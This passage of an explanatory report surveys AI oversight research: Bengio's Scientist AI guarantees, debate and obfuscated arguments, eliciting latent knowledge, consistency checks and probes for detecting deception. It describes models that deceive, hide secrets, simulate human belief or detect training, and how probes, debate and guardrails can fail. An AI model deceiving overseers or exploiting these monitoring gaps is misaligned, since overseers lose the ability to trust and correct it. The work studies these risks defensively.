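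Michael Cohen also co-wrote the two main papers on the Scientist AI, which present imitation as more dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that a system that only imitates human goals could still surpass people, because it could run many copies of itself that exchange information very quickly. One imitation of an ordinary person may not threaten humanity, but it is much less clear that a million fast copies with an ordinary wish to survive would be harmless.

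Researchers at LawZero ran an experiment that bears on whether a model could tell that it is in training. They disturbed the internal activity of language models at one sentence of a text by switching off some activations or adding random noise. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence had been disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing labelled examples, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

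Developers have used dropout, the switching-off method, during training, and they sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model could in principle treat dropout as a sign that it is being trained, which makes the deceptive scenario slightly more plausible. The models detected the disturbance when someone asked about it, but the experiment doesn't show that they would look for it or act on it unprompted.

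### How the Scientist AI would work

The Scientist AI proposed in 2025 combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues want it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build more capable AI safely. The 2026 paper is mainly about the predictor.

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. Calculating it exactly would mean starting with a very broad range of possible explanations, giving simpler ones more weight, and then reweighting them all by how well they account for the data. Nobody can do the full calculation, so developers train the predictor to approximate it.

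#### Recording who said what

Before training, developers would convert most text into records that somebody said something, as described earlier. For example, a page by the Flat Earth Society becomes a record that the society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, which is true even though the claim itself is false. If a robot in a novel begs its owner not to switch it off, the predictor learns that an author wrote this plea, and its task is to explain why people write such things rather than to write them itself.

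The predictor then has to infer whether the claims are true. For each claim in a record, the system must consider its truth as one possible reason the source made it. A second model, the Explainer, suggests possible reasons, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

A model that learned to imitate a company's brochures would praise the company's new drug, whereas a predictor would treat the company's claims as evidence. Suppose the predictor initially gives a 50% probability that the drug works, and the company then says that it does. If the company would say this about 95% of effective drugs and 80% of ineffective ones, its claim raises the probability only to 54%. An independent laboratory then reports that the drug works. If it would do so for 90% of effective drugs and 10% of ineffective ones, the probability rises to 91%.

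Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become the main explanations because a single fact can explain many records. For example, if a drug works, that fact helps explain reports from several laboratories, patients' accounts in different languages and measurements in medical trials. They treat this expectation as an assumption to test experimentally, since most text outside science and mathematics contains few directly verified facts.

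#### Learning from fixed data

The predictor learns from a dataset that stays fixed throughout a training run. Consequence invariance also restricts how developers choose between versions of the model. Suppose a company releases five versions for a week and keeps the one whose forecasts come true most often. This violates consequence invariance because a version that pushes events towards its forecasts has an advantage, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so during training.

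The formal definition involves swapping future outcomes that were equally likely beforehand. It requires training to treat a predictor the same as the version of it with those outcomes swapped. In the earlier example, where a number moves up or down in response to forecasts, a predictor could steer the number towards +5 by making a rise more likely when the number is below 5 and a fall more likely when it is above 5. Swapping up and down turns this into a predictor that steers towards −5. A predictor that stays the same under the swap therefore cannot steer towards either number.

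It could still steer the number towards zero, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. The definition therefore doesn't exclude every preference. Imperfect predictors will also rarely satisfy it exactly, so Bengio and colleagues apply it to the training process instead. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to verify from a system's behaviour whether the definition is met.

#### Withholding harmful answers

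The guardrail applies the harm check from the bank example to every answer. The scaffold withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives this a 55% chance. It also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the user receives only a notice that there is no prediction.

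The 2026 paper measures the added risk in odds. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. This measure is sensitive to rare disasters. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand multiplies the odds by about 100, although it adds only about a hundredth of a percentage point to the probability.

The method assumes that withholding an answer is safe. But if someone asks whether a storm will hit a town, withholding the answer could lead to deaths. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis.

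Limiting the risk from each answer doesn't limit the total risk. If 1,000 answers each multiplied the odds of harm by 1.01, and the effects accumulated, the odds would rise by a factor of about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole period of use. Their argument assumes that an ideal predictor, used with the guardrail, would stay below this limit, and developers would have to check that assumption for each use.

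### The probability of a dangerous predictor

With enough computing power, training should bring the predictor close to its ideal target. But developers will always stop short of this, and an imperfect predictor might be dangerous by accident. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability of this at every stage of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

By this definition, a predictor is dangerous if using it with the guardrail, rather than never answering, would raise the odds of the specified harm above the overall limit. Bengio and colleagues define the two terms on the right by grouping predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones.

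- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous predictors in any band.

To use invented numbers, suppose that, before training, at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most 10⁻⁹ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

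The proof is short. Whichever band a training run reaches, the chance that the predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The difficult part is showing that this product is small.

Even if dangerous predictors are rare among random networks, training might still find them. Networks that can translate French are also extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them reliably because translating French lowers the loss. The theorem therefore compares predictors within a band, where all have about the same loss, so selection for low loss does little to favour the dangerous ones. Consequence invariance rules out the other obvious way training could favour them, which is by rewarding predictors for causing particular outcomes. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to be linked to something else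 that affects training, such as how quickly a network learns.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated mistakes. To cause such a harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly while answering enough other questions well to stay in its band.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from random networks to good ones. Random networks almost never predict well, so most of them are poor evidence about the rare networks that do. If an inner optimizer were an efficient way to predict well, inner optimizers might be common in the low-loss bands where training ends. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because the pattern of errors needed for harm would still be rare within a band. Their reply depends heavily on whether the errors are related.

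### When errors share a cause

Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users before severe harm occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only to convey scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

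A smaller example shows why independence matters. Suppose harm occurs only if the predictor misses 30 warnings, and it has a 0.1 chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 30 is 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. If one mistaken belief causes all the misses, the chance is 0.1. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such a belief would make the harm 10²⁴ times as likely as 30 independent misses would.

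Neural networks use the same internal features to answer many questions, so their errors on different questions can be expected to share causes. The predictor in the mental-health example might wrongly learn that distressed people who stop complaining are getting better, and so underestimate the danger for every withdrawn user. Since the theorem defines danger by a predictor's effects, this predictor could count as dangerous without having any goal.

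An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a geometric version of the argument that shows the same weakness. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. Within a band, the arrows have roughly equal length but can point in any direction. Suppose that 1% of the dimensions matter for the harm, and that a predictor is dangerous only if these dimensions account for at least 5% of its arrow's squared length.

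If all directions are equally likely, the appendix's formula limits the share of dangerous predictors to about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ with 10,000 dimensions, but to about 13% with 100 dimensions and the same percentages. Errors that occur together reduce the number of independent dimensions, so they can make the limit much higher. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises.

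The guardrail has the same weakness, because its harm estimates come from the predictor whose answers it checks. A false belief that makes an answer dangerous can also make the answer look safe. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. This would help most if the other checks used different data and methods, so that one false belief couldn't make them all fail.

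### Objections and replies

Nobody has measured R_shell or C_bad. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice, but that experiments could still prove their claims wrong. Researchers could train many networks, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that R_shell is small.

Finding none would be much less informative. If researchers tested 1,000 randomly chosen networks from a band and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident only that the share was below about 0.3%. To be equally confident that it was below one in a billion, they would need about three billion tests. Confidence that the share is very small will therefore have to come mainly from theory.

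No one has built the system that would turn ordinary text into records of who said what. Its mistakes could be serious. If it recorded a company's claim as a measurement, the predictor would accept the claim as true. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system should treat most material as claims by default, and the predictor should express uncertainty or abstain when the data are doubtful. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the experiment on disturbed activations but no test of a trained Scientist AI.

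The guarantee is also limited by the data, because it compares the predictor with an ideal reasoner who has the same records, which may be incomplete. If the records contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, the ideal reasoner may underestimate the danger, and a predictor that makes the same mistake counts as safe. A predictor with the mistaken belief about withdrawn users also counts as safe if the data support that belief. Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest predictor would be uncertain when it had little evidence, and that this uncertainty would make the guardrail more cautious. This should help with dangers for which there is at least slight evidence, but much less with those that nobody has considered.

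A predictor that never acts may also struggle to learn what causes what. Records might show that people who take a vitamin are healthier, but not whether the vitamin or their income is responsible. Scientists often settle such questions by running experiments. The Scientist AI could learn from experiments that people have already run, and under the 2025 proposal it would also design new ones. But people would have to run these, which could be slower than letting an AI agent run them.

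Cost may be the most serious practical problem. Developers would have to convert a huge amount of text and then train the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. Considering many possible explanations before each answer would also take more computing power. Meanwhile, other companies could keep building more capable agents.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor needn't be less capable than a language model. Their converted data keep all the information in the original text, and ordinary program code can do the searching and other work that requires action. They argue informally that the same amount of data and computing power would be enough, but they haven't tested this. The Scientist AI also doesn't have to outperform agents, because it could check them, though it must be ready before agents become too dangerous.

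Retraining an existing language model on the converted data would be cheaper than training a new one from scratch. Bengio and colleagues suggest this as a way to test the approach, but the retrained model might keep some of the drives it learned from human text.

Another objection is that the design only moves difficult choices elsewhere. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the scaffold has to choose between forecasts when several could each come true. Designers also have to define the harms that the guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. They reply that theirs doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This reply is reasonable for a predictor with no goals,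 but an agent that needed the guardrail's approval might learn to exploit gaps in the definition.

The safety argument covers only goals that arise within the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude:

- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- deliberate misuse, and questions or documents designed to manipulate the system
- data or starting assumptions that someone has rigged to produce harmful predictions
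- agents built on top of the predictor
- interactions between several predictors
- the full problem of latent knowledge, which they address only in part.

Some of these, such as honest mistakes, are more ordinary ways for a question-answering system to do harm than a hidden goal. A small bound on hidden goals does not limit how often these ordinary failures happen.

### Conditions that today's chatbots fail

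Today's chatbots fail several of the conditions on which the safety argument depends:

| Condition | Typical chatbot |
|---|---|
| Training data separate facts from people's claims | Fails, because it learns to continue ordinary text |
| Training never rewards the effects of answers | Fails, because raters and users reward answers they like |
| Data stay fixed during training | Met in pretraining, but not when the model learns from ratings of its own new answers |
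| The evidence determines the best answer | Fails when graders prefer a flattering answer or a confident guess |
| Nothing carries over from one question to the next | Fails if it remembers its users or earlier parts of a conversation |
| A guardrail compares the harm from answering with the harm from silence | Partly met at best, because ordinary safety filters usually screen content without making this comparison |

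A language model that has only been through pretraining is closer to a pure predictor than one that has also been through post-training. It learns from fixed text, and nobody rewards it for how readers respond. But it learns to reproduce human writing, including lies, threats and pleas for survival, so it could acquire human-like drives through imitation. Post-training adds rewards for approval. Developers could remove those rewards, but they also use them to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

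If a chatbot doesn't meet these conditions, its developers can't use the 2026 theorem as evidence that it has no hidden goals, though failing them doesn't prove that it has any.

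## Checking answers that the overseer cannot verify alone

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot has no hidden goals, so people who rely on one have to check its answers. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could factorise 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that it is 83 × 97. Other answers take an expert months to check, and some cannot be checked at all.

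| How to check the answer | Example question | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | Does this program sort any list? | The tests may miss an unusual list |
| Formal proof | Does this theorem follow from the axioms? | The formal version may differ from what people meant |
| Wait for the outcome | Will this firm go bankrupt within a year? | The result comes late, and the forecast may have influenced it |
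| Expert judgement | Is this 100-page argument sound? | Experts are slow, scarce and sometimes wrong |
| No direct check | Would this patient have lived on the other drug? | Nobody ever observes the answer |

Scalable oversight methods let a weaker overseer judge the work of a more capable system. They matter most for the cases in the last two rows, where the overseer can't check an answer just by running a program or waiting.

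### Mathematics with and without a machine check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased internal model. They concern 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One mathematician would need almost 14 years to check all the manuscripts at a rate of one per week.

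For many of the results, OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof. For the rest, readers have to trust the text or work through it themselves.

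OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs, according to Retraction Watch. These 17 make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure counts only the faults that someone found in the first day, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he was worried about the proofs without a Lean check.

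Lean is good at catching sign errors, since a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before. But a formal proof can take far more work to write than an ordinary one. The research institute Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. The written proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the written proof could cite a deep earlier theorem that had to be proved from scratch in Lean.

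OpenAI had handled a smaller release differently in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that the company took responsibility for their correctness. This much attention is feasible for ten results, but with hundreds, OpenAI left much of the checking until after publication.

Even a successful Lean check may not verify the text that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the proof in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, although the original expression is 1. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1),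 and Lean accepted the result, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the original proof had been confirmed.

The same researchers found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code for OpenAI's most famous result, a September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it assumes more and proves a weaker bound. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong.

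They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. People can still check a particular translation carefully.

How much the mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants. Anders Hansen, who co-wrote the paper, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the code, provided the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check it separately.

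Other results rely on expert judgement alone. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't yet check it. Outside mathematics, expert judgement is often the best check available, because no formal language can settle whether a drug is safe or a policy is wise.

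### Debate

An overseer who can't judge an answer alone can ask a second AI system to look for mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those written by paid human reviewers 63% of the time. But the model also reported bugs that didn't exist, so the overseer needed a way to check its critiques.

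In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed making two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The system that persuades the judge gets a reward and the other gets an equal penalty, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

Suppose the judge wants to know how much a charity spent last year. The accounts list 4,096 payments, and the judge has time to check one receipt. The true total is £3.8 million.

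1. Debater A answers £3.9 million, and debater B answers £3.8 million.
2. A has to divide its total between the two halves of the list. It claims £2.0 million for the first 2,048 payments and £1.9 million for the rest.
3. B names the half that it disputes, here the second. A divides that half in the same way, and B again picks the part it disputes.
4. After 12 divisions, one payment is left. A claims that it was £105,000, and B claims that it was £5,000.
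5. The judge looks at the receipt, which is for £5,000, and B wins.

A can't hide a wrong total by dividing it differently, because two correct halves would add up to the correct total. At least one half must be wrong, so B can follow the error down to a single receipt. If A had told the truth throughout, any objection from B would have led to a receipt that supported A. Either way, the judge learns which total to believe by checking one payment out of 4,096.

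Irving and colleagues described the advantage of debate using complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge working alone with limited time can confirm answers that come with short proofs, and the problems with such answers form a class called NP. With the help of two ideal debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins a large board game with perfect play, where an ordinary proof might have to cover an enormous number of possible games. In a debate, the judge needs to see only one of those games, because each debater chooses the moves that are worst for the other.

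This reasoning depends on B being able to find the false half each time. With a list of payments, B can add up the numbers, but many arguments are harder to search.

### How to hide an error in a long argument

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater splits the candidates for the smaller divisor into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. One of these claims is false. The honest opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If the opponent has to name the false claim, it must guess, and it will probably guess wrong and lose.

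In this case the honest debater could explain the quick test to the judge instead, but an argument about medicine or economics may have no such shortcut. A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose flaw neither side can find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated each other, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. It isn't enough for the honest debater to say that the argument must have a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

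Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras give the two debaters different jobs in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and labels its probability too high or too low. The debaters repeat the process with that claim until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

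The estimator can cast doubt on a flawed conclusion without finding the flaw, by giving each step a somewhat lower probability. The prover gains from challenging a step only if it knows more about that step than the estimator's probability reflects. A prover that has built an argument too complex for anyone to find the flaw usually can't tell which probabilities are wrong either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent has. In the older versions of debate they analysed, an honest debater might need vastly more.

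The most important condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. An argument with 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be true, isn't stable. If each step has a 99.9% probability of being true, the probability that they all are is about 37%. At 99.99% per step, it rises to about 90%. The claim about the 600-digit number has this form, so the new method wouldn't settle it. An argument supported by several independent kinds of evidence is a better candidate, because no single estimate decides the result. The paper is theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not test how often real arguments are stable or whether language models can be trained to play the two roles well.

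### Experiments with human and model judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. Human judges, some with mainstream views and others sceptical of those views, decided whether claims about Covid-19 and climate change were true. Each judge talked either to two AI advisers who argued for opposite sides (debate) or to one who argued for a single side (consultancy).

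Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The largest gain was 15.2 points, for judges with mainstream views on Covid-19 claims. Sceptical judges who had started with the wrong answer became only 4.7 points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues also used language models as judges. Models instructed to take on human-like backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 69.8% for models without such instructions and 70.1% for the human judges.

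Earlier experiments mostly used reading tests in which the debaters could see a long story and the judge could not. This setup uses a gap in information to imitate a gap in ability, and it lets researchers look up the correct answer afterwards. Early results were poor. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people short arguments for two rival answers, written by other people, and found that the arguments did not help them answer more accurately. Adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either.

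Later versions allowed longer exchanges and worked better. The main results were:

| Experiment | Judges | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) | People | One human consultant | 74% | 84% |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) | People | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) | Language models | No help | 48% | 76% |

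The second and third rows look more impressive than the first partly because the comparison is easier. A judge who has no help and hasn't read the story can do little better than guess. Khan and colleagues let the debaters quote the story, and a program marked genuine quotations. Some of the 28-point gain therefore comes from letting the judge see relevant passages, which a single truthful adviser could also provide. Michael and colleagues made a fairer comparison, since their consultant could quote the story too. However, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge had to detect the lies without an opponent's help.

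In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of debate's benefit by having weaker language models judge stronger ones on reading, mathematics, science, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task when researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When both had the same information and the debaters were only more capable, the results were mixed, and the judge sometimes did about as well alone.

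That result is discouraging because oversight of very capable systems is mostly limited by the overseer's ability. The overseer can often see the same documents as the system but can't follow what the system does with them. Quotations are also unusually easy to check, but when debaters narrow their dispute to a single step in an argument, a weak judge may still be unable to tell which of them is right.

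Debate is meant to be a training method as well as an aid to judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested it as a training method on reading questions by training a language model to win debates against copies of itself. As the debaters got better at winning, a model that judged them became about 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, to be more persuasive brought no such improvement. This supports the central idea of debate, that persuasive skill needs an opponent to favour the truth. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also support it, because listeners had no opponent to help them and could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

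### The diamond and the camera

Debate rewards a system for convincing a person, so it can only bring out facts that the person can come to recognise. A system might have important information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call this latent knowledge. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center set out the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK, 2021).

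"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. An AI predictor has learned to forecast what the camera will show after any series of actions. The owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, not just what the camera will show, so they train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in plain language.

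The owners train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, rewarding "yes" when the diamond is in the vault and "no" when it is missing. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well. One translates the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. The other predicts what a person would believe after seeing the camera's picture and gives that as the answer.

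| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph of it over the lens | The diamond | No | Yes |

The predictor may well have represented the photograph internally, because it needs that information to predict that the picture will stay the same when someone moves the stand. But the owners can't see the trick, so if this case appears in their training data, they will label it "yes", and training will penalize the translator for answering correctly. If they leave out every case where they might be fooled, the data can't distinguish the two reporters. The sycophancy test described earlier can't distinguish them either, because a reporter that simulates human belief gives the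 same wrong answer with or without pressure.

Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the translator is not the simpler option, so training may not favour it. A powerful predictor might represent the vault in terms that no person uses, such as the positions of atoms, and translating those terms into "the diamond is there" could be very complicated. Meanwhile, a predictor that understands people already has most of what it needs to work out their beliefs. Better-informed labellers, perhaps assisted by AI, would catch the taped photograph but not a trick too subtle for them and the AI.

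In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, but no proposal solved the problem in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor represents the world. How often ordinary training would produce a human simulator is a separate question, which researchers can study in existing models.

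### Checking answers against each other

An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can still notice that two answers can't both be right. If a system gives a 60% chance that a candidate will win an election and a 60% chance that she will lose, at least one figure is wrong. The chance that she wins and the economy also grows can't be higher than the chance that she wins. A chess position and its mirror image have the same value, apart from special cases such as castling.

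Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that a chess engine far stronger than any person broke consistency rules, sometimes giving very different values to equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4's forecasts of sporting records could get worse and then better over the years, although a record can only improve. In both cases, an overseer can see that something is wrong without being good at chess or knowing the future.

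Consistency can be an early sign of accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how much money a trader could make without risk by betting on both sides of a forecaster's contradictory probabilities. Language models whose forecasts allowed less of this profit also tended to prove more accurate once the results were known. Overseers can therefore learn something about a forecast for 2028 without waiting until then. Asking a model the same question twice also works fairly well as a filter, and cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

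Developers can also train a model on labels chosen for their consistency. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues searched for labels that fitted together logically and that a model could predict, each from the others, then trained the model on them. On tests such as checking mathematics answers and spotting common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels, even though people supplied none. But the method finds only distinctions that already stand out to the model, so it couldn't recover an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

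Consistency checks don't rule out a human simulator, which is a reporter that answers as a well-informed but deceived person would. For example, it may say that the diamond is in the vault, the camera is working and nobody has been inside. These answers agree, but all of them may be false. Passing the checks is therefore some evidence that the answers are true, but not proof in the way that a failed check proves something is wrong.

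### Reading a model's internal representations

If a model's answers can mislead, researchers can try to bypass them by examining its activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text before it produces the next word. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate something about the text, such as whether a statement in it is true.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without telling it which statements were true. They gave a model each statement twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe assigns a probability of truth to each version, p₁ and p₂, and training makes this penalty as small as possible:

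(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time, which would also meet that requirement. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.01. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.25, and if it gives 0.9 to both versions, the penalty is 1.45. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It stayed accurate when prompts encouraged the model to give wrong answers.

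Many features besides truth come in opposite pairs, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same penalty. In one experiment, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each text, and the probe could learn to detect the added word instead of the answer. In another, the texts included a character's opinion, and the probe could learn that instead. The second experiment is close to the worry about the diamond, because an observer's belief can satisfy the penalty as well as the truth can.

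Probes trained on known answers are less likely to pick the wrong feature, but those answers may not be available for harder questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a probe trained on easy questions would work on harder ones. The models in the study were trained to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". The best probe was trained on the truthful "Alice" contexts, then applied to the models' activations when the prompt contained "Bob". It recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. Evidently, the models still represented the right answer when they gave the wrong one.

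More recent work tries to detect deliberate deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and tested them on deceptive behavior such as concealing insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

Those figures are less reassuring for a system with many users. If 1,000 answers in a million are deceptive, the probe catches at least 950 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest ones. Only about one in eleven flagged answers is then deceptive, and someone has to find out which. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising but not yet good enough as a robust defence.

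Simpler methods sometimes do as well as reading activations. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice that assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's sex. In most of their tests, the best way to reveal the secret was to write the opening words of a confession and let the model complete it. In the others, methods that examined the model's internal calculations worked best.

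In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden fact and could recognise it. The vault's owners don't have this advantage. A probe trained on cases the owners could label might generalise to the taped photograph, as the probe in the "Bob" experiment did to harder questions, or it might instead detect what people would believe. The existing results make generalisation more plausible for today's models, whose concepts come largely from human text. They are weaker evidence about a system that has developed concepts of its own.

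### Whether a partial solution is enough

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that safety doesn't require a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). He imagines a predictor that labels statements true, false or unknown. Under his Scientist AI design, it learns from data that separate established facts from claims that somebody made. He expects its confident answers to be true, given enough data and computing power. Its worst failure would then be to answer "unknown" when its internal calculations could have settled the question.

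In the vault example, the owners could then trust a confident "the diamond is there", but should send somebody to look if the answer was "unknown". Bengio considers this asymmetry sufficient for a guardrail, because people can treat every uncertain case as dangerous. The system may be less useful as a result, but it doesn't approve a harmful action by mistake.

Most questions about harm concern the future, so their answers are still uncertain. Bengio proposes asking about the probability of harm instead. For example, the statement "the evidence gives the break-in a probability between 0.90 and 0.95" is already true or false before anyone knows whether the break-in will happen, and a system with enough computing power could work out whether it is true. The guardrail can then block an action unless the predictor is confident that the probability of harm is below a set limit.

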